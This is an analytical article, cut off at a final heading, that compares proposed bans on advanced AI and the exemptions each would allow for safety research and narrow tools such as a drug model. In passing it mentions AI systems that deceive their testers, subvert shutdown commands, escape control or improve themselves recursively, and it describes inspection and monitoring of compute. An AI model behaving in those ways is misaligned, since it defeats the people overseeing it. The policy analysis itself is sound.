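# Safety exemptions in bans on dangerous AI research

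## What is a safety exemption, and why put one in a ban?

A safety exemption allows a named project, or a named class of work, to continue while a ban on dangerous AI research stays in force for everyone else. Suppose a government has outlawed training AI models above a certain size, and a laboratory applies to train one anyway. Its researchers want to study how models deceive the people who test them, and they argue that small models do not do this in the ways that matter. If the government agrees, the laboratory can train its model while its competitors are still banned from doing so. The researchers may find out how to catch a deceptive model, but they will also have a model of the kind the law forbids and the know-how to build another.

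No government has yet faced such an application, because bans on advanced AI with exemptions exist only as proposals. In these proposals, *compute* means the specialised chips that AI runs on, along with the data centres and electricity behind them. The proposals often measure a model's size by its *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Many target compute because it is hard to hide. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out in a 2026 essay on restraining AI development that the most advanced chips depend on a handful of firms, such as the equipment maker ASML and the manufacturer TSMC, and that the data centres are large and use a lot of power.

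In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) divides a laboratory's compute among three uses: serving customers, capability research and safety research. *Capability research* makes AI systems able to do more, or cheaper to build. *Safety research* aims to make them less likely to cause harm, and includes alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing. The same chips can be used for all three, so a limit on arithmetic operations applies to a study of deception in AI models as well as to the next commercial model. Anyone who wants to exempt the study has to write the exemption into the law.

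### Exemption, end condition, licence

An exemption allows some work while the ban stays in force, whereas an *end condition* is a finding or event that lifts the ban for everyone. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, has two end conditions. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do so safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement has 134,015 signatories, according to the institute's list of open letters. It contains no exemption for laboratories that have a good reason to do the work sooner.

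Scientists need evidence to agree that a technology is safe, and some of that evidence may have to come from systems close to those the ban covers. Theory and work on smaller models might be enough. If they are not, a ban with no exemptions that ends only when scientists agree could become permanent without anyone having chosen that.

A *licence* is different again, because getting permission is the normal route. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, and a manufacturer with a sound aircraft expects to pass. Carlsmith would like domestic AI regulation to work this way. Before taking a risky step, a company would submit a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular setting) to a regulator that builds no AI itself. Under a licence, the laboratory with its deception study and a rival with a new chatbot would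 both apply through the same process, whereas under a ban with a safety exemption the rival could not apply at all.

People who argue about bans often fail to distinguish these devices. In the Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a signatory, as saying that the Statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. On that reading, the Statement proposes something that is nearly a licence. One US bill combines several devices. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* of September 2026, which has not become law, Sanders and Casar propose a plain prohibition on superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for people who try to get round it. Other advanced AI development would pause until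 a new federal agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause has an end condition, and what follows it looks like a licence.

### From a preference to a rule

The idea behind exemptions is older than these proposals, and it began as an alternative to bans. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that the world probably cannot stop a technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. But he thought people could influence how fast technologies arrive, and sometimes in what order. He called the resulting policy *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of the others. In biotechnology, that would mean speeding up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and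 sensors while holding back biological weapons.

In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could help against other dangers. So the principle can favor speeding up a technology that others now want to ban, depending on which dangers one thinks are larger and which come first.

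Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, later developed the idea into a general policy tool. They proposed delaying or halting technologies that increase risk and advancing three kinds that reduce it. Sandberg, one of the co-authors, defines the three kinds in a separate chapter, also titled *Differential Technology Development*. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as electronic locks do for nuclear weapons. Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing its source. Substitutes deliver the same benefit with less risk, as clean energy does in place of fossil fuels. Sandberg thinks it is clear that a method of making powerful AI safe should come before the AI itself, because disaster seems likely otherwise. His warning about the limits of the approach also applies to AI. The approach works best where a protective technology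 acts directly on the problem, and worst with general-purpose technologies, whose effects nobody can predict well.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists several ways to slow dangerous AI. One is to move people and money from riskier work to other projects, which is the same as Bostrom's policy. Another is to halt whole categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe, which is a ban with an end condition. A ban with a safety exemption combines the two by halting a category of work but letting the less risky projects in it continue.

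A funder can apply this preference by degrees, giving more to interpretability and less to building bigger models. If one foundation wrongly turns down a good project, another may fund it. Sandberg counts this as a strength of the approach, since a useful safety project needs only one willing backer. Under a ban, however, the laboratory also needs the regulator's consent, which allows it to do work that would be a crime for a laboratory without it. Someone has to specify in writing which work qualifies and what the regulator should compare it with.

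### Three kinds of candidate

Safety research, such as the deception study, is the obvious candidate for an exemption, though not all of it needs one. A team that examines the insides of an existing model may never come near the limit, but the deception study requires a new model above it. Carlsmith cares most about automated alignment research, in which AI systems do much of the alignment work because human researchers are scarce and slow. A ban that permits this has to allow large amounts of computing and access to fairly capable models. Applicants for this kind of exemption claim that their work improves safety more than it increases danger.

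Narrow applications, such as medical systems, are the easiest to support. Hardin describes support among the Statement's backers for controllable AI tools that solve specific problems in health, energy and education. A carefully drafted ban would leave most such tools alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, aims to preserve access to current, safe applications. An exemption becomes necessary when the ban's wording accidentally covers a tool, for instance a drug-design model whose training compute exceeds a limit legislators set with chatbots in mind. The tool's makers are offering a substitute for powerful general AI, with less of the risk and an uncertain share of the benefits. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes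 giving up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and building "tool AI" instead. Carlsmith, discussing this proposal, guesses that the trade-offs will be worse than supporters of such proposals hope.

The most awkward candidate for an exemption is a supposedly safer way to build the banned technology itself, whether superintelligence or something on the way to it. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Hardin quotes in support of the Statement, says that researchers must work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", and somebody may one day announce such a design and ask to build it. Another possibility is whole brain emulation, which reproduces the working structure of a human brain in software. Bostrom allowed in 2002 that it might matter whether superintelligence came through brain emulation or artificial intelligence. A fast programme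 of brain emulation would use a lot of AI labour and compute, as Carlsmith notes, so a ban would have to make an exception for it.

Applicants of this last kind claim to be safer than a stated alternative, usually the way companies build AI today. But if the ban is working, nobody is building AI that way. Without the exempt project, there may be no AI development at all, and compared with that, even a much safer superintelligence can look dangerous. The regulator's decision therefore depends heavily on which alternative it compares the project with.

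### Why let anything through?

Carlsmith calls stopping dangerous work "red-lighting" and approving further development "green-lighting". In this view, a good regime has to plan for both and leave room for safety research and harmless applications in the meantime. Exemptions allow that interim work. Green-lighting is more like a licence than an exemption, and Carlsmith pictures it as a series of standards that apply afresh at each new level of capability, rather than one long pause after which the race resumes as before.

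The main reason to exempt safety research is that a ban's delay is more valuable if people use it to learn how to make models safe. Gan estimates the difference for a hypothetical laboratory whose models have just become able to automate software engineering. If the laboratory pauses both capability and safety research and uses all its compute to serve customers, knowledge of how to make models safe grows at half its usual speed. If it pauses only capability research and moves that compute to safety research, this knowledge grows at 2.16 times its usual speed, so each month of the pause produces more than four times as much. At full speed, the laboratory faces a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months. A twelve-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, cuts that to 15 percent.

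If safety research provides no protection, a one-year pause at the start lowers the risk by less than five points, and only because the laboratory resumes with more chips and spends less time with each dangerous model. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk because a dangerous model is already running during the pause.

These magnitudes rest on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The direction of the result is more reliable because it depends only on dedicated compute helping safety research. But Gan's comparison of pauses leaves out *spillover*, the help that permitted research gives to banned work, which is the objection an opponent of exemptions would raise.

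A separate reason for exemptions is to keep the benefits of AI, though this supports exempting narrow applications more than safety research. If safe superintelligence would save lives, delaying it means more deaths. Carlsmith starts from about 60 million deaths a year, or 0.75 percent of the world's population, and adds a rough figure for other threats to civilisation. He concludes that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. If less capable AI tools can reduce deaths during the delay, less is lost by waiting, so an exemption for medical systems can strengthen the case for the ban.

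Exemptions may also make a ban easier to accept. Carlsmith's impression is that plans with no provision for approval or for harmless uses are less likely to be adopted. The researcher Thomas Larsen, whose reply Carlsmith reports, counters that "just shut it all down" is simpler, and perhaps closer to what many members of a coalition for a ban believe. Exemptions are less likely to win over people who reject the ban altogether. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes the think tank AEI's complaint that a moratorium by one country would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". Exemptions would reduce the delay, but they would probably add bureaucracy, because granting them requires staff, and they would do little about China's advantage.

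### Every exemption is a way through

An exemption raises the worry that people will use it to get around the ban. Gan writes that when all research stops, an inspector checks that no compute is training or improving models. When safety research continues, the inspector must also check that the compute set aside for it is really used for safety work, which Gan accepts is hard to tell from capability research. In the deception study, for example, the first step is to train a large and capable model, which a company would also do to develop a product.

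An honest applicant can do damage too. Its methods may leak, its staff may leave, and its published results may help developers who are breaking the ban. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that pace, a developer breaking the ban with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. Progress might slow during a real ban, with fewer people and chips at work on it, but ideas leaking from exempt projects would speed it up, as would AI systems that do research. Inspections are another source of leaks, because inspectors may need a laboratory's most sensitive secrets to judge a safety case. If rival states staff the inspectorate together, each will assume that the other is collecting those secrets for its own use.

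How much a violation matters depends on the hazard. In 2002, Bostrom contrasted ozone-destroying chemicals, where a ban that some people break may be good enough, with self-replicating machines loose in the environment, where a single breach could be fatal. People who think advanced AI is more like the chemicals can accept a list of exemptions and a few bad decisions about who gets one. Those who think it is more like the machines will want very few exemptions or none, and may want to stop alignment research on powerful models as well. Even Carlsmith, who wants that research to continue, grants that if the danger is extreme enough, a regime that only prohibits could still be worth having.

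## Which projects would current proposals let through?

Current proposals all leave much AI work legal, but in different ways, and a project that is legal under one could be a serious crime under another. Some proposals define the banned work narrowly. A ban on superintelligence, for example, does not cover a program that reads X-rays, so the program's makers need no exemption. Other proposals ban a wide class of work and then list exemptions. The difference matters most in doubtful cases, because a developer that thinks its project falls outside a ban can start at once, and the state has to prove it wrong afterwards, while a developer that needs an exemption has to wait for an answer.

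Two imagined projects help compare the proposals. One is the deception study, which needs a large new model. The other is a drug company's model that predicts how the human body absorbs and breaks down a new medicine. A ban can accidentally cover narrow tools like this one.

### Two thresholds in a draft treaty

The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and sit on its governing council. The coalition would stop AI development well short of superintelligence, before AI systems can automate AI research, and might keep it there for decades.

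The treaty lets anyone train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs the coalition's approval, and inspectors monitor the run. The treaty prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP. This limit is low enough that it would have prohibited the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting it too high would do enormous harm. They also expect better methods to make models at the limit more capable by the time a treaty takes effect.

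To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate the world's AI chips and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their rated speed, they would pass 10²² FLOP in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10²⁴. A small group could therefore break the approval rule unnoticed but could hardly break the outright ban without a bigger cluster.

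Inspectors in the monitored facilities would first check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Initially, they would need continuing physical access. Scher and colleagues want the coalition to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, because finer control would allow more safe uses with fewer inspections. The number of projects a ban can safely allow therefore depends partly on the quality of its monitoring equipment.

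A developer with approval for a medium-sized run could use only training methods from an approved list, and inspectors would check that it used no others. The United States and China would also each try to verify compliance independently, because Scher and colleagues assume that neither government will trust the other not to run secret AI projects.

The treaty's exemptions, called carve-outs, are in Article IV(4). They can cover safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and can permit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

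### The drug model applies for permission

Suppose the drug company starts with a prototype that needs 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. This is below the lower threshold, so the company can train it without permission, although it has to use a monitored facility if it wants more than 16 of the chips.

The prototype works, and the next version needs 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The company now picks a training method from the list, applies to the coalition's authorities for approval and waits for their decision. If its engineers discover a method that gives the same accuracy with a third of the compute, they cannot use it, because it is not on the list. Inspectors who found it in the company's code would take it as evidence of forbidden research.

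The final version needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the upper limit, and can go ahead only under the exemption for medical technology. Somebody then has to decide what counts as medical technology. If the company trains the model only on molecules and blood samples, the decision is easy, because the model can do little outside medicine. But the company may prefer to start from a general language model, which can also read the medical literature and discuss its predictions with chemists. Such a model can probably write software too, so it is medical mainly in how the company plans to use it. Scher and colleagues intend the exemption for "safe, application-specific AI activities", which fits the model trained only on molecules and blood samples.

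The deception study is harder to classify. Its researchers would apply under the exemption for safety evaluations, but an evaluation normally tests an existing model, and this study begins by building one. The coalition has to refuse the study if it reads the exemption narrowly, but with a broad reading it may have to admit any company that wants to train a powerful model and promises to test it afterwards.

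Scher and colleagues would probably prefer the narrow reading. They call automated alignment research, the kind of safety work that Carlsmith most wants a ban to permit, "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". They argue that the first AI systems able to do this work may not be good enough to solve the hard problems quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them adds to the danger that the research is supposed to remove. The approach also requires systems that are already aligned, or that people can safely put to work even if they are not. Scher and colleagues accept that it might succeed if companies had a detailed plan and took far more care than they do today, but they do not think anyone should be confident that it would.

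### Which ideas may researchers pursue?

AI would keep advancing under a limit on compute, because the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling, by about threefold a year in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Each year, inspectors would have to look for clusters a third the size of the previous year's, until ordinary consumer computers became a worry. A single advance, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement about 7.2-fold, equal to around two years of progress. Someone may also find a different way of building AI that needs few specialised chips.

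Article VIII of the treaty therefore restricts research as well as training. It permits research on particular applications, such as the chemistry in the drug model, and divides restricted research into a controlled class, which can continue under supervision, and a banned class. Although the engineers were trying to cure people, their cheaper training method probably belongs in one of these classes, because it would help to train a chatbot as readily as a drug model.

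These restrictions are hard to verify because ideas take up no space and use no electricity. Scher and colleagues think governments can still verify them because so few people can do the research, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview these researchers, gather intelligence and run whistleblower programmes. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs they approve, which would be a sign that someone had done restricted research elsewhere.

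This argument has weakened as AI systems have begun to do research themselves. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, describes an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR attributes most of the acceleration to using AI in research and development. If models do much of the research, a government can interview every qualified person in the country and still miss it.

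Scher and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. They write that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments will have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would take more invasive measures. Their draft focuses on training and lets people keep using the models they have. A treaty that began now might have to restrict use as well, in which case a safety team that only runs an existing model could need an exemption too.

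### Banning an aim, or a combination of abilities

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has proposed a much narrower ban. It would cover only large training runs intended to automate AI research or to develop other technologies that could cause a catastrophe. Small runs would be legal whatever their purpose. Under this ban, the drug model, the model in the deception study and the next commercial chatbot could all be any size.

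A ban on projects that "aim" to automate AI research could miss a company that trains a model to write software for its customers. The model may also be able to do AI research, because much of that research consists of writing software, but the company might never have intended this, or might never admit that it did. Read literally, the ban would cover a laboratory that openly sets out to automate alignment research, since alignment research is AI research. Without an exemption, the ban could permit most commercial work but forbid some of the most ambitious safety work.

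In Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the proposed restrictions depend instead on whether a system combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is very good at one task, but it is neither general nor autonomous. A self-driving car is autonomous, but it can only drive. Aguirre would let people build systems that are strong in one or two of these properties, with more regulation for two than for one, and would require approval before anyone trains a system that is strong in all three. He would also limit how fast a system runs and cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the draft treaty.

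He argues that most of what people hope to get from AI, such as new medicines, does not require a machine that can replace a person in everything. This "tool AI" can provide it while people stay in charge. The drug model is a tool of this kind, and its 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is far below his cap. But the three properties come in degrees. A language model that answers a chemist's questions is a tool, but it stops being one when somebody connects it to software that lets it act by itself.

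A later version of Aguirre's proposal, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) quotes with approval in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, deals with systems that are more than tools. It would let developers continue to build narrow tools, as well as systems they can reasonably expect to be well below the current frontier in software development, cyber and autonomous capabilities. They could build more powerful systems only after demonstrating to a capable independent authority, "with high assurance", that sufficient alignment, control and oversight exist.

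This leaves developers free to do a wide range of work and requires a licence for everything beyond it. If the authority approves a stronger system, the frontier rises, and other developers can build somewhat stronger systems without asking anyone. The deception study fits the scheme badly because its researchers want a model that deceives its testers, so they can hardly show that it is aligned. They could offer strong controls and close oversight, but the proposal also requires alignment. A rule for licensing products will often block a project that needs to study a badly behaved model, unless the rule includes a separate exemption.

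### One project for the whole world

A ban can also exempt a single project. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed this in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Their consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. It would be highly secure and focused on safety, and its members would jointly support it and share the benefits. Narrow AI would stay legal outside it. The drug company could therefore continue on its own, but the deception researchers would have to join the consortium or stop their work.

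A single exempt project is easier to monitor than fifty, faces no competitive pressure to hurry, and removes the need to compare rival applications. But everything then depends on whether that project is safe. The consortium would be safer than several companies racing each other, but under a moratorium without a consortium, no one would be building advanced AI at all. The three authors did not address how to make such a moratorium politically feasible or what laws and rules would enforce it.

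*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, left open whether to allow an exception for one supervised project. The draft treaty that researchers at the institute published that November allows no such project during the halt. Scher and colleagues mention a joint global project as an alternative to their plan, but reply that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align advanced AI. They list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, along with wide agreement that alignment methods for superintelligence work and an alignment field with years of success in solving problems. The supervised project in MAGIC would help to find out whether advanced AI can be safe, whereas under the treaty researchers would have to find out most of that before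 the project began.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Unlike these proposals, the American bill by Sanders and Casar (S. 5493 in the Senate) covers possession as well as development. One of its two overlapping prohibitions concerns superintelligence itself. According to their one-page summary, this means a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The term also covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. Because a system that only matches people would count, the definition includes much less capable systems than the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which concerns AI that significantly outperforms everyone.

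The bill's other prohibition covers systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits. As Schlangen explains in Reason, nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of them, and using the system only inside a company counts as deploying it. The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives further examples: a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions.

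Once the bill's pause on advanced AI ends, developers would submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before starting and obtain its final approval before any public release. The approvals apply only to systems outside the two prohibitions. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the ban on superintelligence as permanent, so only another act of Congress could end it.

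The definitions exclude most narrow systems. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke enthusiastically about possible medical breakthroughs. The drug model does not match people across a broad range of tasks, so it is not a superintelligence. But a narrow system would still be covered if it had even one of the precursor traits. A model that predicts how molecules affect the body can also predict which ones are poisonous, and someone could use this to design a chemical weapon. Whether the drug model is legal would depend on how much help counts as "uplift". As far as its sponsors have described it, the bill has no medical exemption like the one in the draft treaty.

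Safety research is in a more difficult position. The deception study needs a model that can deceive humans, which is a listed trait, so the researchers could not legally train, own or pay for one. The rule would also affect researchers who only examine the insides of existing models. They need their own copy or access to someone else's, and possessing a model that can automate AI research would be an offence. The draft treaty, by contrast, would let people keep and study the models that exist when the halt begins.

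The sponsors' summary mentions no exemption for safety research, but it is only a page long, so the bill may still contain one. The summary does give the new department the task of supervising the destruction of any superintelligence and "the removal of dangerous capabilities", such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command. Whoever removes those capabilities would have to work with a dangerous model, and would learn something about safety by doing so. But this work would be limited to systems that already exist, and would not allow a laboratory to build a deceptive model to study.

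Some people who work on safety still support the bill. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, who says of the gamble on superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Someone who thinks the danger is near may consider the bill worth the lost research.

### What the critics object to

Writing in Reason, Schlangen mainly objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do, even if they have done no harm. He points out that the sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both traits, so by the sponsors' account it would outlaw models that the leading laboratories already have.

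The general complaint will not trouble supporters of a ban on superintelligence, since its purpose is to act before harm occurs. The sponsors compare their penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which apply even if no weapon is detonated. The point about existing models is harder to answer. A pause would stop companies from building stronger models, but a ban on possession could force them to give up the ones they have, and their safety teams would then lose the models they study.

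Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Scher and colleagues write that the field cannot reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous capability. A scientist may train a model for a harmless purpose, aware of some chance that it will turn out to be good at deception. If a prosecutor can call this reckless, with up to 20 years in prison at stake, careful scientists may avoid legal work. A clear exemption would protect them, and so would a procedure for asking in advance whether a project is allowed.

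Marcus also objects, though he supports an AI agency and thinks a pause of several years may be necessary. He calls "a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI" too broad and says that it would guarantee that the United States falls behind. He was responding to the announcement on 3 September, when the full text was not yet public, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes. The summary that followed prohibits developing and deploying superintelligence, which is narrower than the ban on all research that he described, and the bill directs the United States to seek agreements that would ban superintelligence everywhere. Until other countries sign, though, the American ban would be unilateral.

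Marcus's objection to permanence is stronger. A company has little reason to spend money proving that a system is safe if no proof can make the system legal. Marcus prefers Aguirre's wording because it gives companies a reason to do safety research by setting a demanding standard they can try to meet. He also thinks the bill is naive about benchmarking, the testing of AI systems against standard tasks, and he worries that authoritarians would manipulate the rules. If the definition depends on human performance across a broad range of tasks, developers can argue about which tasks count, and so can officials who want to favor or punish a company.

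### Casar's narrower bill, and one in Britain

By November, Casar was proposing a smaller measure, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Schlangen describes an interview with the podcast *Machine Gods* in which Casar called the bill a priority for the next Congress and said it might even attract Republican votes. Casar thinks developers should not let the process run freely until people have better control of it, which is an end condition, though a vague one.

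A ban of this kind would allow the drug model, and it would allow the deception study as long as the study's model could not automate AI research. But the skinny bill could restrict automated alignment research as much as the original, because an AI system that runs experiments on how to align its successor may also be improving that successor. When asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed back to the September bill. According to Schlangen, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it. A short bill could still permit safety work, but its drafters would have to say how an inspector would distinguish that work from recursive self-improvement.

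A British bill with a similar purpose would prohibit superintelligence and "monitor and restrict" its precursors, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced it in Parliament. Restricting precursors rather than banning them could leave room for supervised research on systems that the American bill would prohibit outright. The British bill is unlikely to become law because it is a private members' bill, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

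### Research under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is already law, and it restricts research far less. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models that exist "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system before it reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Work covered by either provision falls entirely outside the Act, so researchers do not have to apply for an exemption. Article 2(6) is a *purpose test*, a rule that permits an activity because of its declared aim.

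In Europe, the Act does not prevent the deception study, however large its model, as long as the model stays in the laboratory. The drug company and a company developing a chatbot can also develop their models freely, and have to comply with the Act only when they want to sell or use them.

European lawmakers could exempt research because they were mainly regulating products. They wanted to protect people from AI systems that employers, police forces and companies use on them, and a system in a laboratory does not yet affect anyone in this way. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have placed duties on the developers of the largest models before training began. People who want to ban superintelligence also worry about the laboratory, because someone might steal a dangerous model or the model might escape. If they copied the European research exemption into their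 ban, anyone could build a superintelligence as long as they used it only for science.

The table compares the main proposals with the EU Act. "Outside" means that the developer needs no exemption.

| Proposal | What it prohibits | What can continue, and by what device | Deception study | Drug model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research that advances general AI | Small runs without permission; medium runs with approval; exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology | Only if it counts as a safety evaluation | Free when small, needs approval when medium and an exemption when large |
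| Forethought | Large runs that aim to automate AI research or develop other catastrophic technologies | Everything else, by definition | Outside | Outside |
| Aguirre, 2025 | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP, with a further cap on running speed | Tool AI, under rules that tighten with autonomy, generality and intelligence | Depends on the model's size and abilities | Allowed, perhaps with some regulation |
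| MAGIC, 2023 | Advanced AI development by anyone else | One exempt project; narrow AI, by definition | Only inside the consortium | Outside |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence; any system with a precursor trait | Less advanced AI, by definition; other advanced AI with approval, after a pause | Prohibited, because its model can deceive humans | Outside, unless it could help to design weapons |
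| Casar's "skinny bill" | Recursive self-improvement, until people have better control | Everything else, by definition | Outside, unless its model can automate AI research | Outside |
| EU AI Act | Certain harmful uses, with rules for many others | Scientific research, by a purpose test; development before sale | Outside, while the model serves only research | Outside until sale or use |

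## Safer than what? Three meanings of "differentially safe"

A list of permitted subjects, such as medical technology or safety evaluations, doesn't specify how safe a project on the list has to be. A legislature could exempt only projects that are "differentially safe", but that phrase has at least three meanings.

A project passes an absolute test if its chance of causing a catastrophe is below a fixed limit. It passes a comparative test if it is less dangerous than another route to the same capability. It passes a net-effect test if exempting it lowers total risk. A project can pass one of these tests and badly fail another.

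### A fixed limit

Other dangerous industries already use fixed limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives some examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In British nuclear power, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

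An AI regulator could set a similar limit, for example a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe over twenty years for each exempt project. It would then need to examine only that project, without guessing what anyone else will do. Koessler and colleagues also think that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for people to talk themselves into accepting whatever risk they face.

The risk is hard to estimate because there is no record of AI catastrophes, whereas an aircraft maker can test parts for thousands of hours and consult decades of accident records. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision, and they worry that limits would encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. For now, they would mainly use a limit to work out which abilities make a model too dangerous, and then test models for those abilities. In the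 drug company's case, one such ability might be designing a new nerve agent.

AI companies have made little progress in setting their own risk limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer it covered below 25 percent on defining how much risk the developer would tolerate in terms that outsiders can verify.

A limit on each project's risk also does not limit the number of projects. If a hundred independent projects each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is about 9.5 percent.

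### Less dangerous than another route

Comparisons are usually easier than absolute estimates. An engineer may have no idea how likely either of two models is to help a terrorist, and still be fairly sure which is more likely to. European transport regulation has a comparative rule, known by its French initials GAMAB, that requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, 2025).

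AI companies make similar comparisons when they assess *marginal risk*, the difference between the risk with a new model and the risk in a baseline situation. As of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks indicated that the baseline could include their competitors' models. Anthropic's framework, for example, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent safeguards passed a danger threshold, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little risk. Williams and colleagues object that this lets the least responsible company set the standard for the industry. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

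The comparison makes more sense for some harms than for others. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model that anyone can download adds little risk if it only repeats what cheap and accessible tools can already do. The deception researchers could argue the same under a ban that leaves existing models in circulation, provided that their new model is no more capable than those. This argument is more convincing for misuse, where a criminal may need only one good tool, although Williams and colleagues note that two models can be more useful to a criminal than either alone. The argument is weak for loss of control because, as they point out, if one risky model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, a second could double the probability, and the two might make each other's behaviour worse.

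The baseline for a comparison can also change over time. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. With the second baseline, each new model can look only slightly worse than the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable. If a regulator accepts a 5 percent increase in risk over the previous exempt model every year, the newest exempt model will be about twice as risky as the first after fifteen years. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this kind of comparison a slippery slope.

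Applicants may mean different things by "safer". In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues found that AI developers have compared their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models and their competitors' models. If a regulator let applicants choose the baseline, they would probably choose the one that made their work look safest.

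### Total risk with and without the exemption

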